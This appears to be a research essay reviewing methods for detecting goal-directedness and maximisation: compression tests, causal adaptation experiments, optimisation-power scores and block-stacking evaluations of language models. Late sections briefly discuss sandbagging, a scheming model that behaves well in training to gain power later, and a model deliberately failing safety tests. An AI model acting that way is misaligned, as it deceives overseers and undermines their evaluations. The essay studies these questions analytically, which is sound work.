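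Even if maximising utility is the same as making something compressible, compressibility need not be evidence of maximisation, because the two arguments compress different things. Orseau and colleagues compress the record of what a system did, using the observer's codes, whereas Wentworth compresses the state the world ends up in, using a code derived from the goal. A triangle that runs in circles leaves a very compressible record, which is evidence against its wanting a balloon.

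A compressible world also does not show that anything was maximising. Any process that makes some outcomes more common shortens the average description in a code that gives those outcomes short strings. A falling stone does this if the code has short strings for stones on the ground. Wentworth accepts this in the comments on his post, where he says that the world may be "being optimized" in his sense without any optimiser.

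The amount of compression isn't a good guide to competence either. A commenter called localdeity imagines typing 100 digits of his choice, which picks out one possibility in 10<sup>100</sup>. Raising his net worth to exactly a trillion dollars picks out only one whole-dollar amount in about 10<sup>12</sup>, but he would find it much harder. Wentworth answers a similar example by saying that resources such as energy and money have uses elsewhere, so if we include the rest of the world in the description, using them up makes other things harder to compress. That is reasonable, but it means we have to describe the whole world before we can measure how well someone has optimised one part of it.

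Applying the equivalence to the device forecaster's own rules removes the contrast that the method depends on. For example, suppose the wall-following rule gives the prescribed move a probability of 99% in each situation. The logarithms of these probabilities form a utility function, and a system that maximises it at each step follows the wall. The same table of numbers therefore describes both the rule and the goal. Orseau and colleagues can tell agents from devices only because they don't allow this translation. Their agents may have only balloons as goals, and their devices may react only to one cell and the last move. Because of these restrictions, a long description can count against the agent hypothesis, so the restrictions need a justification that the mathematics of compression can't provide.

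Levine mentions one difference that remains after the translation. In the neuroscientific version, an agent also values information for its own sake, while an ordinary maximiser values it only as a means to something else. Suppose a mouse gives up some of its cheese to sniff at a corridor when nothing it could learn there would affect what it does next. Valuing information for its own sake can explain this choice, whereas a utility function over cheese can't.

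### Behaviour that is too small to compress

Kenton and colleagues object that in very simple settings there is nothing to compress. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice has a policy we can describe in one bit, and no goal will shorten that. (They also object that the method looks only at what a system actually does, so it might mistake an object that happens to suit some purpose for an agent.)

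The one-move mouse is nearly as simple. If it reliably goes to the cheese, this favours "it wants cheese" over equal odds on each of its four possible rules by only four to one, or 1.39 nats, and more trials wouldn't increase that. If the agent forecaster has to consider a goal for each rule, she has no advantage.

I think this objection limits the method without refuting it. A goal is a short description only if it replaces many separate instructions. For a small behaviour, the method gives close to even odds, which is the right verdict on a mouse that we have seen make only one kind of choice. But this means we can't use the method to check a disputed case by reducing it to a simple experiment. Large behaviours pose a practical problem because the agent forecaster has to compute the best move for every goal on her list. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out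 that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

### A test with a real opponent

Once its lists are fixed, the method can give a negative result, as it did for the circling and wall-following triangles. It treats maximisation as one of two hypotheses, whereas Dennett's procedure starts by assuming rationality. Unlike most other measures of goal-directedness, it also gives the opposing hypothesis a proper model, which learns from experience, allows for exceptions and starts with an equal prior probability.

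A positive result shows only that near-optimal pursuit of a listed goal predicts the moves better than the listed reflexes do, which is less than the word "agent" suggests. For the direct path, this is good evidence against a particular kind of reflex. It isn't evidence against satisficing or incomplete preferences, because neither description covers them, and a system of either kind will get whichever label fits it less badly. To test maximisation, we would have to include models of these alternatives, with the same map and the same freedom to change course. We would also need a model that guesses at random, so that a random walker could be identified as one.

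## Test whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change

A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A plumber who wanted to stop the flow would fetch a bigger rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would also adapt, changing its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

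Kenton and colleagues also describe experiments for finding systems that adapt in this way. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, these experiments need no list of candidate goals, and they work even on a mouse that has only one choice to make.

### From experiments to a diagram

The procedure uses two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which describes how that object-level variable depends on the others. The mechanism variable for the mouse's move is the mouse's policy.

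Suppose we put a mouse on the same grid every day, and it can learn only from previous days. If we block its path once, we change an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adjust its policy. If we make the floor slippery every day and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle, we make a mechanism intervention. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Choose the object-level variables and give each one a mechanism variable.
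2. For each pair of variables, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the variable we changed to the one that responded.
3. Check which of the arrows between mechanisms are terminal, meaning that they start from something the system cares about for its own sake.
4. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, label V a decision and W a utility.
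5. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect to the same agent.

In the third step, we call the arrow from W's mechanism to V's terminal if it passes two checks. First, we cut W off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds to W's, W isn't merely a means to something else. Second, we cut V off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism stops responding to W's, it was responding because of what V could bring about.

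### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so

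$$EU(\text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

Going left has an expected utility of 0.3. The difference between the two options simplifies to

$$EU(\text{right}) - EU(\text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

which is negative when exactly one of the probabilities is below one half.

| Intervention | *p* | *q* | Going right | Going left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
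| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the move | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| More slipping | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Right |

A mouse that learns about these changes and maximises expected utility will switch sides when we move the cheese or reverse the ice. We therefore draw arrows from the mechanisms for the cheese and the mouse's position to the mouse's policy. If we only made the mouse slip more often, it would keep going right and look as inflexible as the rock. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against agency unless the intervention would have given an agent a reason to change.

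Now we check which arrows are terminal. If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care about the ice, so its position was only a means to getting cheese. If we carry the mouse to a square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to care where the cheese is. The arrow from the cheese passes both checks, so the move is a decision and getting the cheese is its utility.

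Moving the cheese wouldn't change the policy of a mouse that can see it, because "go where the cheese is" works equally well in all the places we usually put it. To test whether the mouse adapts, we'd have to change what its steps do instead.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every agent and no spurious ones if five assumptions hold:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
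2. Whatever mechanism interventions we make, every agent maximises expected utility in every decision context.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. We can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way we like.

The first assumption excludes some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own utility only by influencing how somebody else behaves.

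The second assumption is the most important for maximisation arguments. If a decision has two options, 0 and 1, the fifth assumption lets us make the agent's utility equal to its choice, so that choosing 1 yields a utility of 1. The second assumption then implies that the agent chooses 1. If we reverse the connection so that choosing 0 yields a utility of 1, it implies that the agent chooses 0. The policy has changed, so we draw an arrow. When we cut the decision off from its effects, every policy has the same expected utility, and under the third assumption the agent doesn't switch without a reason. The arrow is therefore terminal, which identifies the variable as a decision.

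Without the second assumption, the agent might keep choosing 1 after the reversal because it is content with 0, and we wouldn't find its utility variable. The proof also uses the assumption to show that the procedure never labels the wrong variable as a utility, since a maximiser with a fixed way of breaking ties ignores any change that can't affect its expected utility.

The guarantee that the procedure won't mistake other things for decisions comes from the fourth assumption, which is that nothing except a decision adapts in the relevant way. So the theorem shows that we can pick out the maximisers in a system if everything else in it doesn't adapt like them. This is useful for checking a diagram of a system we already understand, but it can't provide evidence that a real system maximises anything.

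### A satisficer passes too

We can still run the experiments without the second assumption, because we only need to see whether the policy changes. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision, though it may also produce false positives. The variables must include the utility or some step on the way to it, and the utility must matter enough to influence what the agent does. Some interventions must change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

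The procedure doesn't check whether the system's response was an improvement. A mouse that always goes to the side where it is less likely to get the cheese will switch sides whenever the cheese-seeker does, so the procedure gives both mice the same diagram. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's cheese-hater, this mouse shows that we can know which outcome a system responds to without knowing whether it wants that outcome.

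Suppose the mouse on the ice is a satisficer that habitually goes right and is content to get the cheese at least 40% of the time. It goes left only if going right would fall short of 40% and going left would reach it. This mouse does the same as the maximiser in every row of the table. It also passes both terminal checks, since it has no reason to switch when its choice makes no difference. The procedure therefore produces the same diagram for both mice.

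The maximiser and the satisficer behave differently when switching offers only a small advantage, so an experiment that tests only large changes would miss the difference. Suppose *p* stays at 0.75 and *q*, the probability that the cheese is on the right, is 0.4. Going right then succeeds 45% of the time and going left 55%. The maximiser goes left, but 45% is still good enough for the satisficer, which goes right. It switches only once *q* falls below 0.3.

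A cruder satisficing mouse changes direction whenever it is dissatisfied, without considering the alternative. Suppose we carry it to the right-hand square whatever it does. If the cheese is usually there, the mouse is satisfied and sticks to one direction, but if the cheese is usually on the left, it keeps changing direction. Its policy responds to the cheese even though its moves have no effect, so the arrow isn't terminal and the procedure doesn't label the move a decision. Most people would probably say that this mouse is after the cheese as well.

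In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many changes of environment and goal. They say that exact criteria for identifying decisions and utilities hold if the agents are ideal game-theoretic players. They suggest measuring how well a system adapts by its worst-case regret, the largest gap between what it achieves and what it could have achieved. Across all values of *p* and *q*, this is 0 for the maximiser, 0.2 for the careful satisficer and 1 for a mouse that always goes right. Regret therefore distinguishes the three, but to calculate it we had to assume that the mouse wants only cheese.

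Researchers again assume maximisation when they use adaptation to draw further inferences. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) includes an algorithm that mixes two interventions in randomly drawn proportions, estimates the proportion at which an agent's optimal decision changes, and uses it to infer probabilities in the agent's environment. Our maximiser switches at *q* = 0.5 and our satisficer at 0.3, so someone who mistook the satisficer for a maximiser would draw the wrong conclusion from its switching point.

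Testing for adaptation may be enough to answer some safety questions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content and tries to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Earlier researchers had argued that such a system has no incentive to change users' opinions, because its utility depends on the model and not on the users. But developers often train the model on past clicks, so if users started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. This would be evidence that the system influences users in a goal-directed way, whether or not it finds the best possible recommendations.

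### Where the system ends

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is cold. If we replace the heater with a device that cools, the thermostat will still turn it on in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, as do the rock and a plumber who chose it to fit the pipe.

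Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it generally won't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

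It also makes agency rather easy to find. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post about the paper, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replies that humans would have had different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex comes from a decision by evolution. He would like to identify "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

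This distinction matters for the risk arguments. If we worry that a deployed system will find new ways round our attempts to stop it, we need to know whether the system itself will adapt, and how quickly. The fact that its developers would have trained it differently in other circumstances is little evidence either way.

Carey's more general objection is that there may be no objectively right way to decide what counts as a physical system's policy and what counts as a representation of its influence on the world. The definition is easy to apply to a diagram that already separates policies from everything else, but physical systems don't come with such labels. Everitt agrees that the method relies on a division of variables, but thinks repeated games provide a natural one. For example, a program that chooses between slot machines bases its policy in each round on earlier payouts. If we leave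 out the individual rounds, we can draw an arrow from how the machines pay to how the program chooses.

Everitt adds that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He thinks the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise.

### Models that learn within their context

Repeated trials give a clear division only if a system's policy stays fixed within each trial. Roman Leventov, another critic in the discussion of the post by Kenton and colleagues, objects that an agent capable of reflection can change its policy after a single event. Language models raise this problem too, because text in their context window can change what they do while their weights stay fixed.

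*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a model that makes repeated attempts at a task and keeps a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards. It writes the resulting policy as

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *q* here for the description of the task, and *C*<sub>t</sub> for the record available at attempt *t*. If we define the policy as the whole function from possible records to actions, it never changes, and the model is as frozen as the thermostat. If we define it as how the model acts given its present record, it can change after every attempt. The same model may then pass the test.

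*VLRLA* (2026) shows that a robot-control model's improvement can depend on access to its history. The model repeatedly tried to adjust a bottle and place an empty cup. Its success rate gradually rose when it could use its history, but stayed near zero when the experimenters erased it. When they repeatedly gave the model the history of its first attempt, it improved once and then stopped. We would therefore conclude that the model learns from its attempts if we counted its memory as part of the system, but not if we counted only its weights.

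The definition requires a system to adapt when the effects of its actions change, though, and a model can get better at a task without doing this, by copying earlier attempts that went well. The title *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* suggests that models largely improve this way. A model that only copies may do badly once the same movements have different effects. To test this, we could reverse the robot's controls between attempts and see whether the model reverses its commands to compensate. *Zeva* (2026) describes a model that might do so, because it records what it saw, what it did and how the scene then changed, and uses this record to choose its next action while its parameters stay fixed.

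A change in behaviour also doesn't have to serve the goal we have in mind. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), keeping experience from earlier tasks in context reduced the number of unfinished attempts on every benchmark. But on SWE-bench, which involves fixing software, and BIRD, which involves querying databases, agents submitted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

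### The choice of variables

Even after we settle where the system ends, which variables count as the decision and the utility depends on which ones we include. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If we include all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the utility if we leave out the readings. The abstract of *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton et al., 2024) therefore describes discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

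Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to support their broader argument that any measurement of agency depends on the choice of a boundary, causal variables, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, someone could call any change in a thermostat's output adaptation, or say that the thermostat never adapts because it always gives the same output for the same input. They call these choices arbitrary.

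That seems too strong for the thermometer. We can use the three diagrams to answer different questions about the same events, and none of them falsely predicts what would happen under an intervention. Kenton and colleagues also advise that we should know how to measure and change each variable we choose, and that no variable's value should logically exclude a value of another. These rules leave many choices open, but once we have chosen, an experiment can still contradict our diagram.

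The diagram's level of detail can also change what the goal appears to be. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The detailed diagram contains two agents, a critic whose goal is accurate prediction and an actor whose goal is a high predicted reward, so neither directly pursues the reward itself. If we leave out the critic, the diagram contains one agent that does. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that the simpler one correctly summarises the more detailed one.

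Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under three conditions, we can't turn a group of mechanisms into an adapting agent just by describing it as a single thing. The conditions are that none of the mechanisms in the group responds to any other mechanism, that the simpler description keeps all the information about the group's inputs, and that every intervention in the simpler description corresponds to one in the detailed description. For example, under these conditions a pile of rocks doesn't become an adapting agent when we describe it as one object. The result doesn't determine which description we should use, but it does mean that whether a system adapts isn't wholly up to the observer.

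They then tested whether a group's behaviour can be described as that of a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. With two of the voting systems, these predictions had 95% and 89% less error than a forecast that ignored the changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, they had 9% more error. So the hypothesis that countries act as agents could fail, and in one case it did. But they assumed that the simulated citizens were maximisers, so the experiment couldn't test whether real people maximise anything.

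### What would count against maximisation?

A system can fail the adaptation test, as the rock does, and we don't have to assume maximisation to run it. But satisficers, maximisers and systems with flexible habits can all adapt, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Jørgensen and colleagues allow for alternatives to maximising by making the standard of rationality an explicit part of their definition. They define an agent relative to a utility function and a rule for which policies are acceptable in each situation. The rule can require the best policy, or it can accept any policy that gets the cheese at least 40% of the time, and any policy at all if none can. Our careful satisficer meets the looser standard but fails the stricter one when *q* is 0.4.

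We can still claim that the mouse maximises utility if we change the utility function. If going right is worth 0.2 to the mouse in addition to any cheese, then staying on the right is optimal whenever it succeeds at least 40% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything counts as an agent under a constant utility function, so they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for one whose policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock but not the satisficer that we assume values going right.

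A different set of interventions can refute this explanation too. Remove the ice, and let cheese appear on both sides with probabilities we choose:

| Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left | What the satisficer does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | Goes right, because 50% is enough |
| 10% | 30% | Goes right, because neither side is good enough |
| 30% | 60% | Goes left |

For any utility function over which way the mouse goes and whether it gets cheese, the advantage of going right in the last row is the average of its advantages in the first two, because the probabilities in the last row are halfway between those in the first two. A maximiser that goes right in the first two rows must therefore go right in the last, unless it is indifferent in all three. The satisficer goes left in the last row, so no preference for going right, however strong, can explain its behaviour as maximisation.

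## Score how well a system achieves a goal it was given

A mouse that always picks the worse side passes an adaptation test as easily as one that always picks the better side. Under competence-based definitions, a researcher instead names a goal, such as getting the cheese, and scores how well the system achieves it. She doesn't search for a utility function that fits the behaviour, so she avoids the risk of finding one merely because she searched long enough.

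### Bits of optimisation

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a ranking of possible outcomes. To score the outcome *x* that a system achieved, we count the outcomes that rank at least as high, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the negative logarithm in base 2:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{total number of outcomes}}$$

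An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and each further bit halves that fraction. If some outcomes are more likely than others, we replace the fraction with the probability that an outcome at least this good would occur without the system's efforts.

Suppose a mouse can end up in any of eight chambers, A to H, and ends up in B. Its score depends on which chambers we think are better and on where we think a mouse would end up by default.

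| Ranking | Default | Chance of doing at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best, then B, down to H | All chambers equally likely | 1/4 | 2 |
| The same | An aimless mouse reaches A or B half the time | 1/2 | 1 |
| The same | A and B are behind heavy doors | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| H best, then G, down to A | All equally likely | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| B best | All equally likely | 1/8 | 3 |

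The score also doesn't measure how hard the mouse worked. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagines two buttons side by side. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, though both are equally easy to press. We could try to correct for this by changing the default, since tacos are less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley. But the commenter thinks finding the right default is most of the problem we were trying to solve.

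A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that uses utilities and gives the same score when we double them or add a constant. Measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome achieves this, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. The post doesn't find a satisfactory version.

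The choice of ranking matters most for testing maximisation. Any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky anticipates this, and requires that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of events overall. Naming an arbitrary sequence of thirty flips takes 30 bits, so supposing that somebody wanted it doesn't shorten the description. Orseau and colleagues make the same kind of comparison between agents and devices, and they too must decide which goals have short descriptions. Another commenter on the 2023 post considers a ball that rolls into a large hole more often than a small one. We could define a utility function from where the ball usually ends up, but he remarks that measuring its optimisation power against that function would be a bit circular.

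Even with a ranking fixed in advance, a high score need not be evidence of an optimiser. Yudkowsky says highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation because they would be surprising without it. A commenter on his post replies that we also need to know how surprising they would be with it. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

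### Towers of blocks

A mouse may fail to get the cheese because it can't find it or because it isn't trying, and optimisation power can't separate the two. Everitt and colleagues try to do so for language models. They measure the skills a task needs one at a time, work out the best result those skills allow, and see how much of it the model achieves on the whole task:

$$GD(\pi, c, R) = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi'}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

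Here *R* is the total reward, π is the model's policy and π<sub>0</sub> chooses actions at random. The set Π<sub>c</sub> contains the policies with the same relevant capabilities *c* as the model. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means it does as well as chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its capabilities.

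For example, suppose a model has three blocks that are 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and its reward is the height of the two-block tower it builds. Random towers average 16 cm. If the model can measure well enough to average 17.6 cm but averages 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random out of a possible 1.6 cm, so its score is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, in sets of three, four or five. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro got readings of 9.68, 7.08, 10.20 and 9.82 cm for the same block. There were four main tasks:

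| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | Those three, and building a given arrangement |
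| Combined | Do all this, but measure the blocks first | All five |

In the tasks that involved building an arrangement, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to one status message in five.

To find the best result a model's skills allow in Information Gathering, the researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the larger task 10,000 times, each time adding an error drawn from that record to each block's true height and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is the first term in the denominator. The other tasks used similar simulations with more skills.

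The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: three versions of Gemini, three of GPT and two of Claude. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The results exclude runs that went on too long, usually past about a hundred steps, which happened mainly with the smaller models.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were too small for the data to rule out a full score. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the evaluation, puts these two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and argues that because leading models already score so high, the measure can't show whether later ones are more goal-directed.

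The shortfall often came from too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built its towers without measuring them again.

The scores depended on more than performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on this combined task but still scored very high, because they made about as many when they only had to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for some Gemini models, when the researchers measured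 how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measured skills predicted.

### Laziness, thrift or confusion?

Everitt and colleagues interpret a low score as unwillingness to use a capability, but they also checked some other explanations. Language models often do worse on long texts, so the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The researchers also read the logs and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the task, although some needed a hint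 that their first arrangement might not be the best.

Another explanation is that the model has more than one goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Suppose a model's main goal is a high tower, but it also has a slight preference for fewer steps. Each extra measurement tends to improve its answer when it only has to estimate a height. But when it has to find the two highest blocks, another measurement helps only if it changes the choice, and confusing two blocks that differ by a millimetre lowers the tower by only a millimetre. So a model that perfectly maximised a combination of height and speed could measure less in the larger task, as the real models did, and would score below 1. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people and animals always weigh their explicit goals against others, such as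 saving energy.

A high score can be misleading too, because the researchers infer a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model that measured every block only once, in both the small and large tasks, would build poor towers and still score about 1. To rule this out, Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks take less drive than long ones. They argue that if this were false, they wouldn't have found the shortfalls they did. The shortfalls show that some models tried less hard on the long tasks, but they don't show that any model tried its hardest on the short ones. *GDM paper* suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but this would work only if the model underperformed more on the whole task than on its parts.

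The simulations also draw each error independently, so they don't allow for a model that gets worse at arithmetic when it has many arrangements to consider. If skills interfere with one another like this, the model can't achieve the simulated best result and scores as less goal-directed than it is. Many tasks also can't be divided into parts. Everitt and colleagues hope that goal-directedness on tasks that can be divided will predict goal-directedness on those that can't. The consistent order of the models gives this some support, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

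The definition does deal well with cases where no behaviour can help achieve the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, and a stone that supposedly craves cheese but can't move. Random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour for both, so one might have to call them perfect cheese-seekers. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives them no score, because the best achievable result equals the random one, which makes both the numerator and the denominator zero.

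### Comparing a walk with the shortest route

Arghal and colleagues chose a simpler standard for their language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal on a grid. They used the A* search algorithm to find the shortest routes to the goal and counted how often the model's moves lay on one. Their 300 grids had between 7 and 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes with only one route to the goal.

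The model did worse as the grids got harder. It made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors and was right 66.6% of the time in the mazes. Random moves would be right about half the time on an open floor, where two of the four moves usually bring the walker closer to the goal, and a quarter of the time in a maze without loops, where only one does. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the model's score in the mazes is about 0.55.

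Next they changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping the start with the goal, or exchanging rows and columns. If the model had merely preferred going right, for example, some of these changes should have affected its results. They found no statistically significant differences in any of their measures, and the differences in accuracy and success rate were small.

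This is good evidence against habits tied to a direction. But a walker that never plans a route, and always steps towards the goal unless a wall is in the way, would be perfect on open floors and get worse as we added walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid wouldn't affect it, and swapping start and goal should make no difference on average. Arghal and colleagues compared the model only with the optimal policy, so we don't know how much better the model was than this walker. Running the walker on the same 300 grids would be easy.

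In another experiment the model had to pick up a key to open a door on its way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, which the simple walker couldn't have done. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

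Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because keys help in many games. That would be a habit, or perhaps a second goal. Or the model may have misunderstood the task, because the instructions explained at length that one must fetch the key to open a door. The two-route result is compatible with perfect maximisation, since a maximiser can break ties in any way. To interpret the 75%, we'd need to know how often a random wrong move would lead towards the key.

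Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the grid until the model came near. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and needlessly retraced its steps. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether a model lacked the ability or the goal. The same problem affects the mazes, since a model that misreads the map may take the best route on the map it believes in, so they also examined the model's internals.

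### Driving to someone else's address

In both evaluations, the prompt specifies the model's goal. A taxi driver may take every passenger to the right address by the shortest route without wanting to be at any of those addresses. She may want the fare, or enjoy driving, or worry about complaints. We can't tell which from the quality of her route, but it matters for predicting what she'll do without a passenger.

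Similarly, a model that builds the highest tower on request would presumably build the lowest one if asked, so it has no stable utility function over tower height. It would build the same towers whether it maximised compliance with its prompt or had a collection of habits for responding to different requests. Maximisation arguments are about what a system does when its instructions don't cover a situation or conflict with something it wants, and neither evaluation tests this.

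Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, not any goals it acquired in training. A model pursuing those other goals might get the same score. Carlsmith's schemer, for example, behaves well in training in order to gain power later, so it would have a strong reason to build towers well. *GDM paper* suggests that scheming may require a different kind of goal-directedness, which has more to do with reasoning about means to an end. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with goals of its own might deliberately fail a safety test if failing served those goals.

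### What competence implies about knowledge

Competence can also be used to infer what an agent has learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that if an agent does well in a wide enough range of altered environments, we can work out from its policies how its environment works. They conclude that the agent must have learned a causal model of that environment.

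To see why, suppose a mouse bets on whether some cheese is on the left or the right. Left alone, the cheese is on the right with probability *q*, which we don't know. We announce that with probability *r* we will move the cheese to the left, and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, so a mouse that bets optimally switches from right to left when this falls below one half. If it switches at *r* = 0.375, then

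$$q = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.375} = 0.8$$

The mouse's bets reveal the probability, so the mouse must in some sense know it. If the mouse is imperfect, but its chance of winning is always within 0.1 of the best possible, we can infer only that *q* lies between 0.72 and 0.88 from the same switching point. Halving the permitted shortfall halves this range. The general theorem extends this result to networks of causes, with an error that grows in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small.

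The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as a bet doesn't affect the cheese. It also assumes that we know the agent's utility function. If the mouse secretly preferred betting on the left, we would calculate the wrong *q*. So the theorem lets us infer what an agent knows about the world from its competent behaviour and a known goal, but we can't use it to discover the goal. Learning what the agent knows doesn't reveal its goal either, because a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese needs the same information as one that wants to find it.

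Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents whose actions do change the environment and that pursue goals with several stages. They require only that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would, for every goal with up to *n* stages. They can then calculate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

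$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

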